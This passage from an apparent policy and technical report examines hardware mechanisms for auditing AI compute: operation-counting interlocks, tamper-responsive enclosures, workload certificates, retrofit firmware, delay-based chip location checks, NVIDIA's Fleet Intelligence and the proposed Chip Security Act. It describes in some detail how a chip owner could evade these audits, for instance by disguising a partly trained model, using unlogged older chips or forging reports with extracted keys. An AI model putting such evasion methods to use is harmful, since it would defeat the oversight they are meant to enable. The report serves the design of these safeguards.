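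4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. If it already has an entry for a GPU, it keeps the higher count.

Keeping a separate log entry for each GPU prevents double counting. Suppose GPU A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each GPU kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million GPUs would take up only about 30 megabytes.

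The company could try to get around the limit by exporting a half-trained model and reloading it as new data. To prevent this, the interlock would hash all outside data and accept large amounts only if an auditor had inspected the data or had seen its hash some months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, combining ten runs into one of 10^27 would take more than two years.

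The scheme assumes that each interlock has a count of the operations its own GPU performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this count from performance counters, the kernels' code or power use. Performance counters depend on the GPU that the interlock is supposed to check, and power use gives only a rough figure.

Checking other rules requires more than a count. To determine whether a run uses reinforcement learning, for example, the guarantee processor needs information about which operations ran and how they fit together. In the method Petrie and Aarne recommend for further research, the company's software declares each operation as it happens, and the processor rechecks random parts.

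By one estimate, each GPU would add about 10 kilobytes per second to the log, assuming it runs ten kernels per second. For 1,000 GPUs, the log would grow by about 26 terabytes a month. The assumed rate looks low, because a large language model typically launches hundreds of kernels for each token it generates. At 10,000 kernels per second per GPU, the log would grow by 26 petabytes a month, and the processors would have to summarize it as they went.

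### The enclosure

If the company only has to prove what its GPUs did last month, the enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that inspectors see any tampering on their next visit. If the company has promised not to train a certain model next year, discovering tampering afterwards may be too late, so the enclosure has to disable the GPU before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor.

One way to detect an intrusion is to build a mesh of fine wires into the wall and measure its electrical resistance, which changes if someone drills through. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If they detect an intrusion, a charged capacitor could release a surge that burns out the GPU. A new chip could instead contain thousands of antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently under high voltage and leave the chip unusable.

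A simpler design needs no battery and derives the device's secret key from the exact electrical properties of the mesh. Cutting the mesh destroys the key, so the device can no longer sign certificates. Losing the key might not by itself stop a capable attacker from using the GPU.

The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for an NVIDIA B200, so air or coolant has to pass through its wall. A larger enclosure around a whole server or rack would be quicker to develop, but one successful attack would expose many GPUs. Someone would also have to open it for repairs, unless it held enough spare GPUs to replace those that failed.

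When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on the market had the highest rating in FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers could probably break the best current enclosures. It is unknown how much work each device would take, and this matters for an audit because the company would gain little from attacking a cluster of 1,000 GPUs if each one took a laboratory a month.

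### Changing the rules after delivery

AI methods change faster than hardware, so the guarantee processor has to accept new rules. It installs an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. If the parties are five states and three must sign, no two of them can impose a rule on the rest.

A high threshold also makes it easier to block an update, because *n* − *k* + 1 parties can do so by refusing to sign. If an update needs four of five signatures, two states can block a security fix.

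An owner could avoid a new rule by not installing the software update that contains it. To prevent this, the processor could require a new licence every three months and stop the GPU if it doesn't receive one. Each licence would specify the oldest software version that the owner may still run. This would also work at a site with no internet connection, because the owner could deliver licences through a data diode.

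Compulsory updates would give a blocking minority even more power, because every chip would eventually stop working if nobody could agree on the next version. The 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues therefore lets a chip fall back on a permanent set of basic rules, such as a limit on cluster size. But if the fallback version has a security flaw, nobody can force owners to stop using it.

### From software to a new chip

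Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to add these functions:

| Option | What changes | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program in a TEE signs a record of the code and data | Near term | The owner can run other software instead |
| Firmware | Processors already on the GPU or its board take on audit tasks | 2–4 years if integration is easy | It depends on the vendor and on existing security |
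| Added module | A new network card or plug-in device contains the guarantee processor | 2–4 years if integration is easy | The owner can detach it more easily |
| New chip or board | The vendor builds in the guarantee processor | 3.7–7.9 years | Chips already in use remain uncovered |

Changing the leading chip or board designs would take an estimated 1–4 years, and the new chips would then take 2.7–3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a vendor started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment at scale by 2027, and only the faster options could still come close to meeting that date.

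They expect an outside team to need $10 million to $100 million to build a working version. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining and testing them. They guess that buyers would ordinarily accept a 1–2% increase in cost, or 5% if a regulation required it. At the earlier price of $48 million for the company's cluster, 1–2% would be $480 to $960 per GPU, which would have to cover both the processor and the enclosure.

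### Workload certificates

The GPU and its host CPU could also produce the evidence without a separate guarantee processor. Baker and colleagues outline a system of workload certificates, which are signed records of what a cluster ran. Firmware and system software that the owner can't replace would enforce four steps:

1. When the company loads a job, it declares whether the job trains a model or runs one. It also declares which memory locations or network packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. It doesn't need to declare the code separately, because it loads the code onto the CPUs anyway.
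2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with data from the running job. In training, for example, GPUs regularly combine their results to update the weights, so the declared weights should show that pattern.
3. If the rules require a safety test, the system software runs it on the declared model or confirms that the company's own code did.
4. The chip signs the results. It can also sign a log of the data and leave the checks for later, in a TEE or on computers that the verifier trusts.

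The second step is the hardest. A company could hide a trained model in output that looks harmless, so the software has to track what happens inside the cluster rather than rely on the declared output. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. A limited form of such certificates already exists in software. The startup Mithril Security released an open-source version in 2023.

A job on 1,000 GPUs needs one account that covers all of them. The CPU in charge could list every chip's identity in the certificate, so the verifier would notice an added or missing chip. Each chip could also request proof from the others, signed by the verifier, that they follow the same procedure. Encrypted connections would then keep another chip from taking the place of one that had passed this check.

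The company could still withhold an unwelcome certificate. To reveal this, each chip could have a counter that rises by one with every certificate and can't be turned back, for instance because each step burns a tiny fuse. If the counter reads 412 and the company presents 411 certificates, one is missing. Certificates could also state how many GPU-hours each job used. Those hours, plus the hours the company can show were idle, would have to add up to the cluster's 720,000 GPU-hours for that month.

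These measures fail if the company can switch off the required firmware at night. Vendors could remove the option to disable it, although attackers have found ways around earlier attempts. Vendors could also add a second counter that counts every clock cycle the chip runs without the firmware.

### When some chips keep no record

Even a few chips without built-in audit support can make the audit of a whole cluster unreliable. Baker and colleagues point out that such chips could exchange data without logging it. A CPU without audit support could also send unrecorded instructions to a GPU that has it.

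If 100 of the company's 1,000 GPUs are older models, they provide 72,000 GPU-hours a month for which no certificates exist. The company could also use them to hide the connection between two recorded jobs. The first job trains a model halfway, the company disguises the result on an older GPU, and the second job loads it as ordinary data. Both certificates carry valid signatures, but neither shows that the two jobs were one training run.

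The verifier would have to insist that the company replace the older chips, disconnect them or monitor them in some other way. Replacing many of them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

### Integrated and overlay audits compared

A manufacturer can build in a flexHEG module or add it later, so the table lists it separately.

| | Overlay: taps and recomputation | flexHEG module at the network card | Functions in the GPU itself |
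|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Traffic at the boundary, repeated answers | Traffic between servers, samples of memory and operations | Kernels, data and memory contents |
| Completeness | Good for what crosses the boundary, poor for work that stays inside | Better, but weak for work inside one rack | Potentially complete, if every chip takes part |
| Slowdown | Almost none for taps; varies for reproducible computing | Probably small, not yet measured | Unknown with dedicated circuits; severe with software tracing |
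| Time to deploy | Weeks or months, as a goal | 2–4 years if integration is easy | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Who must be trusted | Guards, and the makers of simple optical parts | Makers of the processor and enclosure | Designer and manufacturer of the GPU |
| Ability to block use | Very limited | Yes, with a strong enclosure | Yes |

A lock that stops GPUs from working without a valid licence could help with the undeclared second cluster, a problem no overlay audit can solve, because the company would gain little by hiding them. This works only for GPUs built with the lock, so the verifier would first have to find the large stocks of older chips and the factories that could make unlocked ones.

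### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

The main objection to integrated audits is that a government can't confirm that a complex chip from a rival country contains no hidden changes. A hidden circuit could leak data or sign false certificates. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) notes that flaws introduced before manufacture can go undetected even after a chip is in use, and that the methods for finding them still take a lot of manual work.

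Supporters reply that the two sides need to trust only a small guarantee processor, not the whole GPU. They could publish its design and let anyone search it for flaws. Inspectors would then take random samples of the finished processors, remove their layers one by one and compare microscope images with the published design. Because modern chips can have up to 100 layers, Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using a separate chip for each layer or examining only the security circuits. Inspectors would also have to confirm that those circuits control the device and are not a decoy.

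Random sampling works well if the manufacturer altered only some of the chips. If 100 of 1,000 chips are altered and inspectors take 20 apart, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one altered chip. If all the chips have the same change, a single sample is enough, but only if the inspectors recognize the change. Changes to a transistor's trace impurities are harder to recognize than extra circuits, although Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that detailed inspection can find some analogue changes too.

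The guarantee processor could also run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues argue that this makes sabotage at the factory harder, because an attacker can't know which circuit the user will load. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's regular structure may make it easier to inspect.

Another reply is to use redundancy. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could do the same check and decide by majority, so that a single false result would not change the outcome. The parties would still depend on two of the three being correct, and the extra processors would give a saboteur more places to interfere with the GPU.

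These replies are fairly convincing for a small processor but much weaker for a GPU that signs its own certificates. Baker and colleagues expect functions inside AI chips to have flaws that the chips' owners can exploit, unless vendors make a major effort to prevent them. They report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024. Separate devices avoid some of this risk because their designers can put security ahead of speed. Two rivals are therefore more likely to agree on an inspected interlock than on a GPU's own certificates.

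### Control functions and new weaknesses

An audit only has to report what a GPU did, but many of these designs can also stop the GPU from running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each AI chip, which would be much more secure than an off-switch in firmware. Whoever controls such a switch could also shut down a rival's data centres during a conflict or put pressure on a company for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

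*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that carelessly designed mechanisms could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Even a modest function can cause suspicion. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned whether NVIDIA's location feature could act as a backdoor, which NVIDIA denies. That feature is optional software, so a built-in switch would probably meet more resistance.

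The 2024 flexHEG design has several safeguards against misuse. The device never sends out information without the owner's permission, owners can compile its firmware from public code, and it can work without a network connection. These safeguards, the signature threshold and the permanent basic rules would together limit what one government could do alone. Only the permanent rules would protect an owner from a group of governments large enough to reach the threshold.

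Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of the prover's own chips could also issue the licences, while the verifier monitored all communication with them. The verifier would learn of every licence but could not refuse one. Losing those few chips could shut down the rest, so the prover would need backups in secure places.

More audit functions also give attackers more to attack. If a guarantee processor can read all of a GPU's memory, an attacker who breaks into it could steal model weights. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for encrypted clusters, an attacker who breaks into one device can read or fake the data of every device that sends to it. An update can often fix a flaw in firmware, but a flaw in the circuits usually lasts as long as the chip. If the enclosure responds to tampering by destroying the GPU, a false alarm could also ruin expensive hardware. The 2025 flexHEG design keeps the tamper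 response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

### Prototypes and vendor commitments

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The designers had started on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 per unit, but they didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that uses detailed power measurements. Neither project is a finished guarantee processor on the data path of a data-centre GPU.

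In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* concluded that full on-chip governance functions were not yet available for most hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates trusted execution environments (TEEs) on AI chips as needing more research before governments can rely on them for this purpose.

NVIDIA made a related commitment late in 2026 to require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize violations. The announced checks help answer the first audit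 question, which devices are present, but don't cover what the GPUs compute.

The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, has a similar focus. It would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

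Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he has nothing in writing and that NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Such a law could bring control functions into AI chips before any vendor has committed to a trustworthy record of what the chips compute.

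## Adding trust to chips already in use

Audit functions in future chips would not help with GPUs already in data centres, including the company's 1,000 GPUs in the running example. To get better evidence from these GPUs, the verifier has to work with the parts of the system that someone can still change.

### What can change after delivery

| Part | Who can change it | What a change could add |
|---|---|---|
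| Driver and host software | The company | Logs, which the company can also edit |
| GPU firmware | The company installs it, but only NVIDIA can sign it | New tasks for processors inside the chip |
| Host server and network card | The company | A component that the verifier trusts more |
| Cables | The company | Network taps |
| Enclosure | The company, with an inspector present | Seals and tamper sensors |
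| Custody | Both sides, by agreement | Guards, inspections or joint control |

After manufacture, nobody can change a GPU's circuits or the keys NVIDIA burned into its fuses. The A100, for example, shipped without measured boot, and an update can't rewrite the permanent code that would have to take the first measurement.

Firmware added later also can't show what the GPUs did before it was installed. If its log starts on 1 December, the company may already have trained a forbidden model in November and copied it elsewhere.

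### Why an update can't vouch for itself

Suppose NVIDIA releases firmware that logs every job, and a company reports that it has installed the firmware on all 1,000 of its GPUs. The verifier sees only messages from the company's machines. The company could keep the old firmware, study the update, and write a program that sends the same messages from an ordinary server.

Putting a secret key in the update doesn't solve this, because the company could read the key out of the file. NVIDIA could encrypt the file, but then the GPU would need to already have a decryption key that the company can't read. An update can therefore provide proof that it was installed honestly only by building on a root of trust that the chip already has.

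This argument assumes that the impostor has all the information stored in the GPU, can answer as quickly as the GPU, and works unobserved. If one of these assumptions fails, the verifier can rely on something other than a root of trust in the update itself: a secret key already in the chip, a time limit that only the real GPU can meet, or physical custody of the GPU.

The secret key works well on Hopper and later GPUs, whose signed reports let the verifier tell new firmware from old. But the update has every weakness of the original root of trust. If a laboratory can extract the secret fused into an H100, the company can forge reports from that GPU, however good the new firmware is.

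Ampere GPUs accept only NVIDIA-signed firmware, but without measured boot an outsider can't easily tell which version a GPU is running. NVIDIA could in principle send these GPUs an encrypted update containing a signing key. A valid signature would suggest that a genuine chip had decrypted the update. But if all chips of a model shared a decryption key, extracting it from one chip would expose the signing key for all of them.

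SAGE showed on an A100 that a time limit can work without a built-in key. The verifier could load an audit program this way and then give it a fresh key. Restarting the GPU would erase that key from its memory, so the verifier would have to repeat the challenge after each restart. If the GPU's owner might cheat, SAGE also needs a trusted device beside the GPU and confirmation of the GPU's model and clock speed. Someone has to inspect the server to establish these, so the time limit depends on custody.

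Custody works on any generation of GPU. An inspector could write the firmware to the board with trusted equipment, then seal the server or put it in a guarded room. The evidence would be reliable from then on, as long as the seal stayed intact or the room stayed guarded. The work grows with the number of servers. If two inspectors need an hour for each eight-GPU server, the company's 125 servers would take them about three weeks. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would take them more than 12 years.

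Inspectors also have to tell real GPUs from fakes. US prosecutors allege that a smuggling ring used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica couldn't return a valid signature, so asking each chip to sign a random number gives an inspector much better evidence than just counting servers.

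### New tasks for processors inside the chip

The most ambitious retrofit would use new firmware to turn the small management processors on current GPUs into auditors.

They could take on the task that Yonadav Shavit proposed for AI chips and hash memory at random moments for a later audit. If each hash covers a small, random part of the memory and a hidden job occupies 20% of it, the chance that at least one of 20 samples hits the job is

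1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%

A sample every minute would therefore probably expose a job that ran all night. This would help the verifier answer the fourth audit question, whether anything undeclared also ran. Network taps help little with that question when the work stays inside the cluster. However, the company would have to be able to reproduce the intermediate values of its legitimate work, or samples of that work would look suspicious too.

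The chip would need little space for the log. It could keep a single hash and update it with each record, as measured boot does, while the host stores the records. If the company deleted or changed a record, rehashing the records would no longer produce the signed hash.

It is less clear whether the management processors could do this work. Hashing all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory at 100 megabytes per second would take more than 13 minutes, and much of the data would change in the meantime. Hashing small samples would avoid this problem, but outsiders don't know how much spare capacity the processors have. Kernel launches may also reach the GPU's front end without passing through the management processors, which then couldn't keep a complete list of what ran.

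Firmware also can't add the separate guarantee processor and the enclosure that Petrie and colleagues want for flexHEG devices. With new firmware alone, the auditor would be part of the chip it audits, and the owner could still attack it with the same laboratory equipment.

The company would also have to trust the update. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so the company can't check whether an update that reads all of a GPU's memory also sends the company's secrets to someone else. A Chinese company would have particular reason to worry about this if the American government had asked for the update.

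### Checking a chip's location

Location verification requires much less of the chip, which only has to sign a random number with a key it already has. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie, a flexHEG designer, cites NVIDIA's documentation as evidence that current chips contain this key. The US government is interested in the method because smugglers have moved export-controlled chips to China.

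A server at a known place, called a landmark, times the signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres

away by fibre. The division by two accounts for the trip there and back. Cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign, so its real distance is usually much shorter.

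The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer than the speed of light allows. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a verifier who suspects that the owner has a radio link should use a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the company says its GPUs are just across the border in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even if the signal travels by radio. The same reply time would be nearly useless for a landmark in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. A reply to Hanoi would have to arrive in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China.

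Signing time matters at such short distances because each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit. A chip that takes 5 milliseconds to sign cannot prove over fibre that it is within 500 kilometres unless the verifier knows the shortest possible signing time and subtracts it.

GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. Transformer reports that developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. It also gives an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's earlier report *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the cost of a software-only solution at less than $1 million for several years. The estimates differ mainly in what they assume about landmarks. The H100 demonstration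 ran on servers rented from Google, which suggests that a verifier wouldn't have to buy its own.

### What a location check leaves open

A timely reply proves that something with the right key was within range when it answered. If nobody has extracted the key, the reply came from the chip. The check is therefore good evidence of which devices are present, which is the first audit question. The verifier doesn't need to repeat it often. Moving 1,000 GPUs to another country takes days, so one challenge a day would make a secret move difficult.

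The reply contains no information about what the GPU is computing. A GPU can sign the number whether it is serving the approved model, training a forbidden one or doing nothing, and the company can switch it to another job within seconds. The chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them.

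A chip that is switched off doesn't reply, so the verifier can't tell whether it is broken, in a warehouse, disconnected or on its way to another country. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay-based checks provide little information during shipping and storage. It suggests using these checks as a first test, followed by a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

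A chip's failure to reply is more useful in an audit than in a search for smugglers. An audited company wants the verifier to accept its claim, so the verifier can insist that it explain every missing reply. A smuggler has no such reason to cooperate and can keep the chip off the internet.

### Recognizing a chip by its manufacturing variation

No two chips of the same model have exactly the same transistors, and the tiny differences affect measurable properties such as timing and power use. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by these differences rather than by a stored key, which an owner with physical access might be able to extract. Their proof of concept recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

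This goes further than Alpay and Alpay's published comparison, which distinguished two models. But a perfect score in a small test is weak evidence about a large fleet. If a method made no mistakes in 100 independent attempts, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an honest company with 1,000 GPUs would have to explain about 30 false alarms in every round of checks.

A fingerprint also has to be compared with an earlier measurement, taken while the chip was in trusted hands. Nobody took that measurement for most GPUs already in use. An inspector could take it at the company's site, but the fingerprint would again depend on a period of custody.

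The company could also replay a recorded fingerprint, as with Alpay and Alpay's timing patterns, unless the result depends on a fresh challenge in a way that no other machine can imitate in time. Location checks also need a fast measurement. If the measurement takes one second and the owner might be able to shorten it, the chip could be up to 100,000 kilometres away by fibre, more than twice around the Earth. The fingerprint could still identify the chip, but not show where it was.

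### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the largest retrofit of this kind so far. The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data on power use, temperature, memory bandwidth, hardware errors and how busy the GPUs are, and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent can read the server's settings but not change them, and its code is public.

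On newer GPUs, the service also uses signed reports to check each chip's identity and firmware, every day or on demand. Support depends on the generation:

| Generation | Monitoring | Signed evidence in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere and Ada Lovelace | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | Yes | No |
| Blackwell and Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Hopper GPUs can produce signed reports for confidential computing, but *RPM Installation*, NVIDIA's installation guide for the agent, lists the agent's attestation as available only on Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential mode. Hopper may therefore be excluded more because of how it makes its reports available than because it lacks a signing key.

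The signed evidence covers only the chip's identity and firmware. The dashboard also shows power and activity, but those figures pass through software on the owner's server. The owner needs administrator rights to install the agent and can remove it with a single command. A dishonest owner could also modify the public code to report that a GPU is idle while it runs a hidden job.

According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, customers can request an inventory report with NVIDIA's digital signature. The signature protects the report from later changes but doesn't guarantee that the underlying data is true. The notes also describe an option to remove machines from the system after they have been offline for a set time. NVIDIA keeps a record of these removals, which an auditor would want to see because a machine that is offline may have been moved abroad.

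The tool can also estimate a GPU's location from the delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers. The estimate is about as accurate as one based on a computer's internet address, according to PC Guide. That is often enough to identify the country. NVIDIA has not explained how it will check locations in government audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. If the owner's agent measures the delay and the chip doesn't sign the reply, the owner could falsify the result.

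### From an optional tool to a requirement

NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service for managing data centres. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to take part.

In early November 2026, NVIDIA reportedly began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to use the previously optional software if they want to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA didn't automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

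According to CBS News, the wider requirement for some cloud providers outside the United States followed on 30 November, along with a promise to visit customers' sites after delivery. A visit can confirm that the servers running the agent are the ones NVIDIA delivered, which the software can't do on older GPUs.

The tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, which is large for a monitoring system but small compared with the industry. The data centre in Cankaya's cost estimate would alone contain 200,000. The 100,000 figure doesn't show how many of the monitored GPUs can sign their reports.

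### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some form of tracking compulsory. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported AI chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification", as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

A later draft among the House Rules Committee's documents replaces "outfitted with" with "secured by". This matters for retrofits because a mechanism can secure a chip without being part of it. After a House committee approved the bill in March 2026, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) listed on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement about its chips, so its reliability depends on the penalty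 for lying rather than on a key in the hardware.

By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, so the act was not yet law.

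Eastland describes the requirement as a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for chips sent abroad. Fleet Intelligence might therefore satisfy it, depending on the Commerce Department's rules. The drafts apply the requirement before a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A GPU that stays in its current foreign data centre or never leaves the United States would probably not need a retrofit.

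### Whether tracking is feasible

Industry groups have opposed the bill since 2025, when they asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility and standards first. They also want developers to validate the technology at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22, because companies have little reason to deploy the technology worldwide until a law requires it. The group also says that NVIDIA has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s.

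Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told Reuters that much of the technology is already built into NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that having chips signal their location was also the cheapest option, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited by Infobae. The article describes this method as harder to evade than site inspections or company statements.

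Supporters have the better argument on basic feasibility, since the physics is simple and the keys exist. The prototypes don't show how often the checks would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips behind slow or heavily filtered networks, or how well they would work against owners who extract keys. These gaps justify testing the system in stages but are weak reasons to wait for a worldwide trial.

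Opponents such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also argue that location features would create new vulnerabilities in the chips. Signing a random number adds little risk by itself, but a software agent with administrator rights and a permanent connection to an outside server adds more, even if its code is public.

When the Chinese regulator raised concerns about backdoors, NVIDIA said that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. The closed firmware makes that denial hard to verify. A location check requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and Infobae notes that the act would reveal where diverted chips are but wouldn't let anyone switch them off.

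The bill could eventually cover more than location. A draft amendment from June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) calls for a study of mechanisms that could reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted or accessed a chip. The technology trade group ITI complains in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that one version raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". ITI fears that foreign customers would avoid American chips if they had to report what they run on them. Audits of computation require workload verification, which would probably meet far more resistance than location checks.

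### How long older chips would stay in use

Even if new GPUs gained proper audit functions, older ones would remain in use for years. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of the changeover covers only frontier AI development, and a GPU that is no longer good enough for that work can still serve models or train smaller ones.

NVIDIA introduced the A100 in 2020 and added it to Fleet Intelligence in 2026, presumably because enough customers still ran it. Six years is therefore a realistic working life for some data-centre GPUs, although the A100 may not be typical.

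Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a vendor started on an audit-ready design in January 2027, the first chips would arrive between early 2028 and early 2031. Customers would buy older designs until then, and if these lasted six years, the last would run until between 2034 and 2037. If the company in the running example replaced 200 of its GPUs each year after the new design arrived, it would still have 600 older ones after two years. They would supply 432,000 GPU-hours a month without built-in records.

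Older chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If total computing power doubled every year, the chips in use at the start would provide one eighth of it after three years, even if none of them failed. But how quickly they could reach a rule's fixed limit on operations depends on their absolute computing power. Running at 40% of a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second each, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, while 20,000 would need less than five months. Owners who wanted to avoid an audit might also pay extra for older GPUs and keep them running longer.
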